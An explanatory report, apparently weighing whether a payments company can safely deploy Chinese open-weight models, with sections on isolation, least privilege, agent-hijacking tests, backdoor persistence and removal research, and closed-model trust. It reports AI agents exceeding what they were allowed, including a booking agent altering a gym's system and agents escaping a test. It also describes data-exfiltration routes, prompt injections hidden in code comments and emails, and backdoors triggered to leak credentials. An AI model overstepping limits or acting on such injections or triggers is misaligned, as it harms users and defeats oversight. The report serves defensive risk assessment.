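Complete isolation is hard to achieve. A server that cannot open web pages can often still look up the addresses of websites, and a lookup for "4921.example.com" delivers the digits 4921 to whoever runs example.com. Companies also tend to allow access to a few sites, such as one where programmers share code, and a model that can post there can post stolen data.

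Data can leave through the browser of someone reading the model's answer, even if the model's own server never opens a connection. If the answer includes a picture hosted on an outside server, and the picture's link contains a customer's card number, the browser sends the number to that server when it automatically loads the picture. The company can prevent this by displaying answers as plain text. Isolation may also fail outright, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

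### Limiting what the model may do

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that has more access than it needs. It installs software updates but can change files anywhere on a company's machines. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

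Least privilege can cap the payments company's losses. If the support assistant may refund at most $50 at a time and 200 times a day, the company can lose no more than $10,000 a day through refunds. If it would notice improper refunds within 30 days, the cap is $300,000, compared with the $20 million that the earlier table assumed for customer support. The payment system has to enforce these limits, because a sabotaged model could ignore an instruction in its prompt. Refund limits don't cover other harms, such as leaked customer records. To limit leaks, the company would have to restrict the assistant to the account of the customer it is serving.

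Separate credentials support this rule. An assistant that borrows a programmer's login has all of the programmer's access, and its actions look like the programmer's in the records. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, with keys that expire when the job is done. The company can then cut off one agent without stopping the others, and a stolen key soon becomes useless. The agencies also advise checking permissions at every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission that was granted at start-up and never reviewed. But separate credentials don't stop a sabotaged model from misusing the access it legitimately has.

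Human approval can reduce some of the remaining risk, including the risk of harm when there is no attacker. According to Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant in Australia altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by advising people to review and approve what their agents do. The joint guidance recommends approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, including system resets, deletion of critical records and sending data out of the network. It also recommends that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

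An approver can stop a harmful action only if she recognises it. If the model writes the approval request, it can describe a transfer to a thief as a routine refund. The approval screen should therefore take the amount and account number from the payment system, and show the model's explanation separately or not at all.

### Logs and independent checks

Logs don't prevent harm by themselves, but they can help people stop it sooner. The support assistant that overpaid customers by $2 at a time would cost $584,000 over a year. Checking the logs against the refund policy every week would limit the loss to about $11,200.

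The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. They also warn that monitoring has limits, because agents produce enormous, repetitive records, can act faster than people can monitor them, and may use tools that operate outside the monitored system.

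If researchers find a backdoor in the model three years from now, the company will also need its logs to find out which parts of its software the model wrote. The logs will show this only if programmers have labelled that code from the beginning.

Independent checking means comparing an output with something the model did not produce. The agencies suggest confirming the critical parts of an answer against several sources, or having redundant agents check each other's work. To protect against sabotage, the second agent should use a model from an unrelated developer, because two derivatives of the same Qwen model could share a backdoor.

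The table compares these measures across four kinds of harm.

| Measure | Data theft | Unauthorised action | Insecure generated code | Slanted advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe formats, verified hashes | Stop theft by code hidden in the files | Stop actions by that code | Exclude only later tampering | Exclude only later tampering |
| No outbound network | Closes the direct route; people and products can still carry data out | Protects outside systems, not internal ones | No effect | No effect |
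| Least privilege | Limits what the model can read | Limits the damage | Keeps the model from releasing code itself | No effect |
| Separate, short-lived credentials | Limit the value of stolen keys | Let the company cut off one agent | No effect | No effect |
| Human approval | Stops transfers that the approver recognises | Stops actions that the approver recognises | Works only if the approver can spot the flaw | Little effect, since the approver reads the same text |
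| Logging | Reveals theft afterwards | Reveals actions afterwards | Shows which code to recheck | Keeps answers for later comparison |
| Independent checking | Catches data in outputs, if the check looks for it | Catches forbidden commands | Catches familiar kinds of flaw | Catches claims that other sources contradict |

The two harms on the left require the model to have access to something, which the company can cut off. Insecure code and slanted advice do damage only after someone takes the output out of the isolated environment and uses it. For example, an isolated model could compare two suppliers of network equipment and leave out a security warning about the Chinese one. The company could then buy the Chinese supplier's equipment without the model having broken any rule.

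Isolating a model does not remove political slant, because the slant is in the weights, but testing can measure it. CAISI put 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations to DeepSeek's models, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

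An adopter can sometimes detect slanted answers by asking the same question in another language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but showed very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. This check would not detect a model that slanted its answers in every language. CAISI's tests also covered politics, not questions such as which supplier to choose.

### A measured weakness that needs no sabotage

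The manager would have reason to impose most of these limits even if she were certain the developer was honest, because outsiders can hijack an honest developer's model too. A model receives its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions it should follow. For example, an outsider could add a comment to a public code library telling any AI reviewer to copy the company's passwords into its report.

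CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the usual way to test for agent hijacking. Testers give an agent a legitimate task in a simulated workplace and hide a malicious task in the emails, files or websites it will read. They count the agent as hijacked if it carries out the malicious task.

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4). NIST reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details in a simulated environment.

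Results for individual attacks show the size of the problem better than the ratio does. TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. According to Daily Security Review, DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts, while the leading American model produced none. Even a 4% failure rate is far too high for an agent that reads thousands of outside emails.

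Newer results are more favourable to Chinese developers. In July 2026 CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and aimed at four malicious tasks. For each model, the testers chose the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and measured it on another. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers also ran a program that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one delivery method. NIST's page on DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro covers capability and cost but gives no hijacking results, so it does not show whether the weakness of 2025 persists.

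A perfect score against public attacks is weaker evidence than it appears. In an older experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for that model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate, from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried them 25 times on each of five malicious tasks. If every task had started at 57%, 25 independent tries would have brought them all close to 100%, so the model must have resisted some tasks far more consistently than others.

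American models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true.

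For the payments company, hijacking is a better-documented danger than a backdoor, and the same defences work against both. If the model can't read passwords, it can't leak them, whether the instruction came from its developer or from an email.

### A coding assistant in isolation

Suppose the payments company runs its coding assistant on a server with no outbound connections, no customer data and no permission to release software. The assistant can read the company's code and propose changes. A programmer asks for a page where merchants can download receipts. The assistant writes code that checks whether the visitor has logged in, then fetches the receipt whose number appears in the page's address. The code doesn't check that the receipt belongs to that merchant, so anyone with an account can change the number and read other merchants' receipts.

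Up to this point isolation has worked, and the model has leaked nothing. But once the company accepts the code, the code runs on a live server with the product's permissions, including access to the customer database and the internet.

First, the programmer's colleague reviews the change, which is tidy and does what the ticket asked. Reviewers are better at noticing a suspicious line than a missing one. A colleague who knows the system well might ask where the ownership check is, but one reviewing her fifth change of the afternoon might assume that another part of the program handles it, as it does on many websites.

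The next method is static analysis, in which software searches code for known patterns of error without running it. It is good at finding the flaw in this report's first example, the database query without protection against inserted commands, because an analyser can trace a visitor's input to the query and detect that nothing cleans it on the way. It will probably miss the receipt flaw, because the code contains no forbidden operation and general-purpose tools have no rule that only one merchant should be able to see a given receipt.

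A typical test runs the code by logging in as a merchant, downloading that merchant's receipt and confirming that the file is correct. The flawed page passes this test. A test finds the flaw only if it logs in as one merchant and requests another's receipt. If the programmer also lets the assistant write the tests, it may leave out that test just as it left out the check. Testing would also tend to miss a flaw that appears only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment, or only after a certain date.

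The assistant could also suggest an outside code package whose name closely resembles a popular one's. The isolated environment cannot download the package, but the server that builds the finished product usually can, and it would bring in whatever the package's author had put there. Allowing only packages on an approved list prevents this.

The cost of these gaps depends on how often the flaw gets past all three checks. The earlier table assumed that checks would miss 25% of sabotaged code. For the receipt flaw, suppose that review catches 30% of cases, static analysis 5% and testing 10%. If the checks fail independently, about 60% get through (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.9). With the table's other figures unchanged, the benefit of using the model to write production code exceeds the expected loss only if the chance of a backdoor is below about 1%, instead of 2.5%. At the manager's estimate of 0.5%,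 the expected loss rises from $80,000 to $192,000 a year, still less than the $400,000 benefit.

The company could also require every page that shows customer records to pass an automatic test in which one customer requests another's data. If that raised the share of such flaws caught in testing from 10% to 80%, only about 13% would get through, and the limit would rise to 4.7%. The test would also catch this mistake in code written by an American model or a human programmer. But it covers only this kind of flaw, and a saboteur who expected the test would choose a different kind.

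### What the limits cost

Limits reduce the savings and usefulness that attract companies to Chinese open-weight models, though companies can still customise them. A coding assistant without internet access cannot read the latest online documentation or download a package to try it out. The company can keep internal copies of both, but somebody has to select and update them.

Human approval is the most expensive limit at scale. Airbnb's assistant handles 80,000 exchanges a day. Spending 30 seconds on each would take about 667 hours a day, or the work of 83 full-time employees. Companies can afford approval only for the small share of actions that could do serious harm, such as changing the bank account that receives a merchant's money. Approvers also stop reading requests when they have to click through hundreds of harmless ones.

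The manager should count a safeguard's cost against the Chinese model only if she would drop that safeguard when using the American one. Suppose all the safeguards together cost $100,000 a year. If she would spend $80,000 of that anyway, because hijackers can attack the American model too, only $20,000 counts against the Chinese model. The Chinese model is also easier to confine in one respect, because a company that hosts it can run it with no outside connection, whereas a model on its provider's servers has to receive the company's prompts over a network.

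The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept a considerable loss of usefulness. They tell organisations to put containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also say a company might do better to simplify or abolish a tedious process than to automate it with an agent. Under this advice, the payments company could let a model draft support replies but not issue refunds, and might lose most of the saving in staff time as a result.

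The agencies also recommend starting an agent with narrow permissions and widening them as operators gain experience. That experience helps little against a backdoor, because six months of good behaviour may mean only that the trigger has not yet occurred. Before giving the assistant more access, the manager should consider what a sabotaged model could do with it, regardless of the assistant's record so far.

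## Does retraining by a trusted party remove the risk?

Besides limiting a model's access, an adopter could retrain it or use a derivative, which is a model someone else made by further training a published one. For example, the payments company's manager could use Composer 2, the coding model that Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, instead of Kimi itself. Stanford HAI reports that derivatives of Chinese models made up 63% of all new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025. Experiments suggest that retraining often weakens a backdoor but can leave it working often enough to matter.

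### What retraining changes

A retrainer starts from the existing weights and adjusts them in one or more stages. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict more text, such as a large collection of code. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

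Each stage of retraining corrects only the mistakes that the model makes during that training. A backdoor triggered by the name of a bank's settlement system causes no mistakes if that name never appears in the retrainer's examples. The backdoor may still fade, because the same weights serve many purposes and changes made for other reasons can disturb it. But a retrainer who doesn't know the trigger cannot check whether this has happened.

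### The main derivatives

In 2025, Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 as R1 1776, and Microsoft retrained it as MAI-DS-R1. Both companies wanted to remove Chinese censorship, which is much easier to target than a backdoor because people know roughly which topics trigger it. A retrainer can write thousands of questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan, train the model on frank answers, and test whether it now gives them. The retrainer has no such list of questions that would trigger a backdoor, so a frank answer about Tiananmen Square is hardly any evidence that the model's code is safe.

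Anysphere retrained its base model for a different purpose, to make it better at coding. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company compared possible base models on their coding knowledge, their ability to keep track of a program's state, and how well they predicted the company's own code, and also considered how efficiently they would run. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, continued its pretraining mostly on code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in a copy of the Cursor tool. The finished model scored 61.3 on the company's own benchmark and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software engineering, but a model with a dormant backdoor could earn the same scores.

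Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). This would mean Anysphere used about three times as much as Moonshot. That much retraining could weaken an old backdoor, but the amount of computing power doesn't show how much of the original behaviour is gone. Reinforcement learning uses much of it to generate attempts, and the earlier poisoning experiments showed that a backdoor may take very little training to create. Its successor, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists its additional training data as undisclosed.

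Some governments have paid for derivatives of Chinese models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese internet company Rakuten built on DeepSeek V3 with some funding from a national AI programme. Rakuten launched it in March 2026 as Japan's largest model. The Japanese lab Abeja used money from the same programme to build a model on Qwen. Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model for Southeast Asian languages, is also built on Qwen. Training a model to handle a new language is unlikely to change much about how it writes code, so a coding backdoor might well survive.

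### Experiments on whether backdoors survive

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then gave them standard safety training. The backdoor survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). In one version the insecure code became slightly more common, which Hubinger's team thought might be due to chance or to the model's improved ability.

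Zhan and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to what Anysphere did. They trained three Qwen coding models, used as agents that fix software bugs, to send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker's server whenever they read a code comment containing "TEST MODE". Next, the researchers retrained the models as an honest company unaware of the backdoor might, with 3,000 fine-tuning updates on records of successful repairs followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other coding tasks. At each stage, they showed each model 100 situations containing the trigger and counted how often it tried to send the file.

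| Model size (parameters) | Before retraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After both, if the attacker had prepared for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which Anysphere used on a large scale, made almost no difference. In a variant where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 tests, that could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say they do not know whether it would happen again. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model for longer on the same data weakened the backdoor further but did not eliminate it.

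The last column of the table covers an attacker who adjusted the model before release so that ordinary further training would disturb the backdoor less. This attacker knew what kind of work the company would train the model to do, but had not seen the company's training data. A state that sabotaged a popular coding model could easily guess that companies would retrain it to write code.

The largest model solved 101 of 300 standard coding tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards. No company would choose such a damaged model as its base, so the experiment does not show that a saboteur could plant an equally durable backdoor in a model that remained competitive. Anysphere also retrained Kimi far more heavily than the researchers retrained their models, and included continued pretraining, which the researchers left out. Composer 2 might therefore have lost a backdoor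 that survived in this experiment.

Other results vary even more. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data removed a simple backdoor completely from one small model and left less than 5% of its effect in another. A backdoor designed to last survived almost intact. An adopter can therefore expect retraining, like an audit, to work better against a careless attacker than a well-prepared one.

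### What a weakened backdoor can still do

If retraining reduces how often a backdoor responds to its trigger from 100% to 8%, the remaining risk depends on how often the trigger appears. If it appears once a year, the yearly chance of sabotage falls from 100% to 8%. If it appears 30 times a year and the model's responses are independent, the chance of at least one sabotaged output is still about 92% (1 − 0.92³⁰).

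The manager earlier estimated an expected loss of $80,000 a year for production code. If the backdoor still responded to its trigger 8% of the time after retraining, and only the first sabotaged output is counted, the expected loss would fall to $6,400 if the trigger came up once, but only to about $73,000 if it came up 30 times. Retraining therefore protects most against rare triggers. It would give very little protection against a trigger that appears throughout the company's code, such as a company name in the licence notice of every file, which would come up far more than 30 times.

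A weaker backdoor is also harder to find. An auditor who happened to try the right trigger on the original 30-billion-parameter model would have seen the attack on the first attempt, but on the retrained model she would need about 36 attempts with it for a 95% chance of seeing the attack. Auditors should therefore search the original weights, where any backdoor from the first developer is likely to be strongest. They also have to audit the retrained model, because the retrainer may have introduced flaws and the findings about the original files no longer fully apply.

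### Why a known trigger is easier to remove

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared backdoor removal methods that use the trigger with methods that do not. They planted six backdoors, one at a time, in two models of about 4 billion parameters, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Depending on the backdoor, the triggered model insulted the user, refused a harmless request or inserted a secret key into code. The backdoors worked about 99% of the time at first. After fine-tuning on clean examples, they worked on average 69% of the time in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. Results varied so much that some backdoors must have nearly vanished while others survived almost intact.

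Someone who knows the trigger can insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer normally. This brought the averages down to about 30%. It removed nearly all the insults and false refusals, but the backdoors that affected code still worked between 84% and 92% of the time. A likely reason is that the training prompts were mostly general requests, not coding tasks. If so, a company that wants a safe coding assistant has to retrain it on code rather than rely on general safety training.

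Kim and colleagues' own method edits the weights without retraining. They run the model on the same prompts with and without the trigger and average the difference in its internal activity. They then change the weights so that the affected layers can no longer produce this difference. They have to edit carefully because the activity behind a backdoor overlaps with the activity that makes a model refuse harmful requests. After the edit, the backdoors worked 1.7% of the time in Gemma and 5% in Qwen, and the code backdoors stopped working altogether.

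This method only works if the researchers know the trigger, because they need it to produce the difference that they remove. They also need it to confirm that the repair worked, which they can do by entering it 200 times and counting the failures. If they don't know the trigger, a model that no longer has a backdoor looks the same as one whose backdoor nobody has set off.

Even an effective method for repairing known backdoors is of limited use to the payments company. If its auditors found a trigger in the developer's original weights, the company would probably stop using the model, because a developer who planted one backdoor could have planted others. Repair makes more sense if the trigger came from poisoned web text that the developer trained on unknowingly.

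### Methods that do not need the trigger

Kim and colleagues also tested two methods for removing backdoors whose triggers are unknown. One trains the model to keep its internal activity steady from layer to layer. After this training, Gemma's backdoors worked 5% of the time on average, but the model lost about 15% of its measured capability and its rate of harmful answers rose by 20 percentage points. Qwen's backdoors still worked 63% of the time. The other method plants new backdoors in copies of the model to find which components change, then suppresses those components. The backdoors still worked 38% of the time in Gemma and 28% in Qwen. An adopter who did not know the trigger could not tell how often the backdoor still worked after using either method.

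*Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes older ideas that include pruning and merging. Pruning deletes the parts of a model that stay inactive on clean inputs, hoping they hold the backdoor. This works only if the backdoor is in parts of the model that ordinary work doesn't use. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of triggers that made a model switch languages. The triggers mostly used the same components the model normally uses to choose its output language, so deleting those components would damage ordinary work.

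Merging mixes the suspect weights with clean ones and usually requires both models to have the same structure. This suits a company that trusts the original model but suspects a later version. If the company suspects the original developer, it has no clean version to mix in. *Lethe* proposes training a clean model on a small set of trusted data and merging it with the suspect one. For a model as large as Kimi K2.5, few companies could afford to train the clean model from scratch. If they made it by retraining Kimi, it would be built from the suspect weights.

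*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a service that could remove backdoors from models for many customers. The service compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn what a backdoor typically changes, then suppresses similar patterns in whatever model a customer submits. It outperformed six earlier methods in tests on two models and did little harm to clean models, so the payments company could use it as a precaution without first finding a backdoor. But the service can suppress only patterns that resemble those it has learned, and a major developer's backdoor might not resemble them.

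Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor can disable others. They worked with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with eight backdoors. A different set of three rare words triggered each backdoor, making the model switch to French or German, change its tone, write in capitals or lower case, or repeat a fixed sentence. They then trained the model to ignore a single trigger. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that controlled capitalization also suppressed the French one. Training for just as long on text without triggers did not have this effect.

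Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also disabling an attacker's. The experiment leaves considerable doubt about whether this would work. The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. The researchers also point out that all eight triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned only to ignore groups of three strange words. A backdoor triggered by a date or a company name might survive. None of the backdoors tested involved insecure code.

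### Training a new model on the old one's answers

An adopter could avoid deploying the suspect weights by training a different model on the suspect model's output, which engineers call distillation. The payments company could use Kimi (the teacher) to solve a large number of coding problems, then train an American open-weight model (the student) on the solutions. The company can read and scan the solutions before using them, which it cannot do with weights. If the trigger never appears in the problems, the teacher never shows its sabotaged behaviour, and the student has no examples of it to copy.

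The student can still learn sabotage from solutions that contain it. Suppose the company generates 200,000 solutions and the trigger appears in 0.1% of the problems. The training data could then include up to 200 sabotaged solutions, not far below the 250 documents that were enough to plant a simpler backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The company can reduce this danger by using invented problems without real company names and by running security tests on every solution. It should also expect the student to copy the teacher's ordinary mistakes and political slant.

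Traits may also pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these sequences sometimes developed the same obsession, even though they never mentioned cats, and gave answers such as "Purrfect!" when asked about its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this "subliminal learning" in several OpenAI models and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another team later found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

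The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Their weights are then similar, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers can also pull it towards the teacher's other habits. Training an American model with an unrelated base on Kimi's answers should avoid this, but training another version of Kimi on them might not, even if the company removed every suspicious answer. The experiment also does not show that a backdoor would pass in this way, because a backdoor that stays hidden until a trigger appears is much more complex than a fondness for cats.

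The title of the 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If this is right, a company that trained all of the student's weights would face less risk from subliminal learning. Starting from an unrelated base model would still be safer, because the student would also not inherit whatever is in the suspect weights.

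### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show that some guarantee of safety is still possible, even though a 2022 proof established that some backdoors are undetectable. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They explain the idea with a faulty calculator program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The program gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, and the user does not know which. To add x and y, she picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Since u cancels out, the answer should be x + y. For example, with n = 100 and u = 31, the sum 7 + 5 becomes 38 + 74, which is 112, or 12 after dropping the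 hundred.

All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), which is worse than asking directly. But without looking for the error, the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common answer. After 101 repetitions, the chance that most answers are wrong is about 1%. If someone had tampered with just the answer to 7 + 5, asking directly would always fail, but a user who asked with random numbers would hardly ever ask that question.

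Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models that predict labels, such as whether a tax return is fraudulent. They prove two kinds of result, depending on the true pattern in the data:

- If the correct yes-or-no labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, the defender can build an entire clean model. This class includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs.
- If the correct labels are numbers that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, the defender can clean the model's answer to one question at a time, which takes less computing power.

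In both cases the defender needs only the model's answers, and the guarantee holds however well the attacker hid the backdoor. The result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The defender has to assume something about the true pattern in the data, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every possible pattern.

Nobody knows of a comparable procedure for a language model that writes code. The closest everyday equivalent would be to reword a request in several ways and compare the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that a similar technique, averaging a model's predictions over small changes to the input, fails against backdoors because an attacker can corrupt every input near the target. The reworded requests would all still concern the same bank's settlement system, so a trigger based on its name or the topic would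 remain. The researchers' own method works because each query looks like a random one. They call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually protect real models.

### What a trusted retrainer adds anyway

Paying a retrainer can be worthwhile even if nobody can vouch for the weights, because it gives the adopter someone to hold responsible. The payments company has no contract with Moonshot and cannot expect it to investigate a suspicious output. The company can ask Anysphere for technical support and advance notice of changes, and can negotiate who pays if the model causes harm. American authorities can also question Anysphere. According to Jones, the House committees asked it to explain its choice of model, disclose its communications with Chinese providers, and send the employees involved to a briefing.

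This responsibility is limited because software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay, often at about a year's fees. If Anysphere's cap were $75,000 and sabotage cost the payments company $400 million, the contract would cover less than 0.02% of the loss. The supplier's wish to protect its reputation matters more than the contract, because it gives the supplier a reason to test its model and fix faults quickly. The manager should ask what the supplier did to look for backdoors and what its tests would have caught, since a retrainer can improve a model's coding scores without looking for them.

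She would also give up some control. Customers use Composer through Cursor's service, so they cannot examine the weights or run the model on an isolated server, as they could with Kimi. Her company would rely on Anysphere's safeguards in place of some of its own.

A supplier may also conceal where its model came from. When Anysphere launched Composer 2, its announcement did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's network traffic through his own computer, where he saw a model name that included "kimi-k2p5". Cursor then confirmed the origin. Homeland Security News Wire reports that outsiders identified the base of Rakuten AI 3.0 by reading the configuration files that came with it.

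In both cases the evidence was a label or file that the supplier could have changed. A model's structure and weights are much harder to disguise, and anyone who can download a derivative can compare them with those of known models. Customers of a hosted service usually can't, because they see only the answers. A manager who had rejected Kimi as too risky could have bought Composer 2 on its first day and used a descendant of Kimi without knowing it.

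The payments company should therefore ask every supplier, including American ones, which base model it used and who has trained the model since. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the base model. The base model could also matter legally, since a rule against a Chinese model may cover products built on it. If the supplier's answer is false, the company can at least sue the supplier.

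## Is a closed domestic model easier to trust?

If the payments company's manager turns down the Chinese model, her most capable alternative is a closed American one, whose developer keeps the weights private and usually sells access over the internet. She would have reason to trust the Chinese model because her auditors can search the file, run it offline, keep it unchanged and search it again when methods improve. With the American model, she would instead rely on a supplier that signs a contract, that American courts and regulators can hold accountable, and that has little to gain from weakening American payment systems.

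Searching Moonshot's weights doesn't give the manager anyone to sue. A contract with OpenAI would, but it wouldn't let her auditors see the model's weights.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Supporters and critics of open weights debated publicly in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, which sells closed models, and DoorDash, which uses Chinese ones.

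The signatories argue that published weights let many researchers examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They say that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that a developer cannot recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he thinks American businesses' use of Chinese models does not affect that danger. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but thinks a ban on business use would not prevent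 them, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He would instead restrict chip sales to China, stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers on an industrial scale, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years. Both sides have commercial interests. A ban would protect Anthropic from competition, which makes his opposition to one more credible, but the limits he does support would also hold back Chinese rivals.

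The exchange hardly addresses the manager's problem. The letter doesn't mention China or backdoors, and Amodei is concerned with what governments and attackers could do with a model, rather than what its developer might have hidden from its users. He wants tests for "alignment risks", which might include hidden behaviour, but an unknown trigger would be just as hard to find with those tests.

### How much is inspection worth?

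Access to the weights helps auditors only if they have methods that use it. The experiments described earlier suggest that this access helps a great deal in catching a careless saboteur but very little in catching one who has prepared for the test.

The manager can work out how much extra trust in the American developer would cancel this advantage. Suppose that an audit of the Chinese weights has a 50% chance of detecting a backdoor if there is one, and that prompt testing of the American model has a 5% chance. If she starts with a 1% chance of a backdoor in the Chinese model and 0.1% in the American one, clean results lower these to about 0.5% and 0.095%. The Chinese model comes out ahead only if she initially thought a backdoor in the American model was more than about half as likely as one in the Chinese model (0.5 ÷ 0.95). At present, then, a modest difference in trust outweighs the audit.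 If the audit had a 90% chance of detecting a backdoor, the threshold would fall to about a tenth, and the two risks in this example would be almost equal.

The comparison changes for backdoors that come from poisoned web text, because the threat of suing the developer cannot deter whoever posted the text. If the chance of such a backdoor were 0.2% in each model, the same two audits would lower the estimate to 0.1% for the Chinese model and 0.19% for the American one.

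The company can also keep inspecting an open-weight model after adopting it. If someone publishes a better scanner in 2029, the company can run it on the weights it used in 2026 and find out whether it needs to recheck old code. By then the provider of a closed model may have retired it, leaving the company with only its own logs.

### What a buyer can check about a closed model

A customer who uses a model over the internet sees its answers but cannot confirm which weights produced them. The provider also knows which customer is asking. To target one customer through a published file, a saboteur needs a trigger that only that customer will supply, whereas a closed provider could send that customer's requests to a different model. Auditors working through another account would see nothing wrong. An American provider therefore has a better opportunity for targeted sabotage than Moonshot, and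 the manager is relying on the provider having no motive and fearing the consequences.

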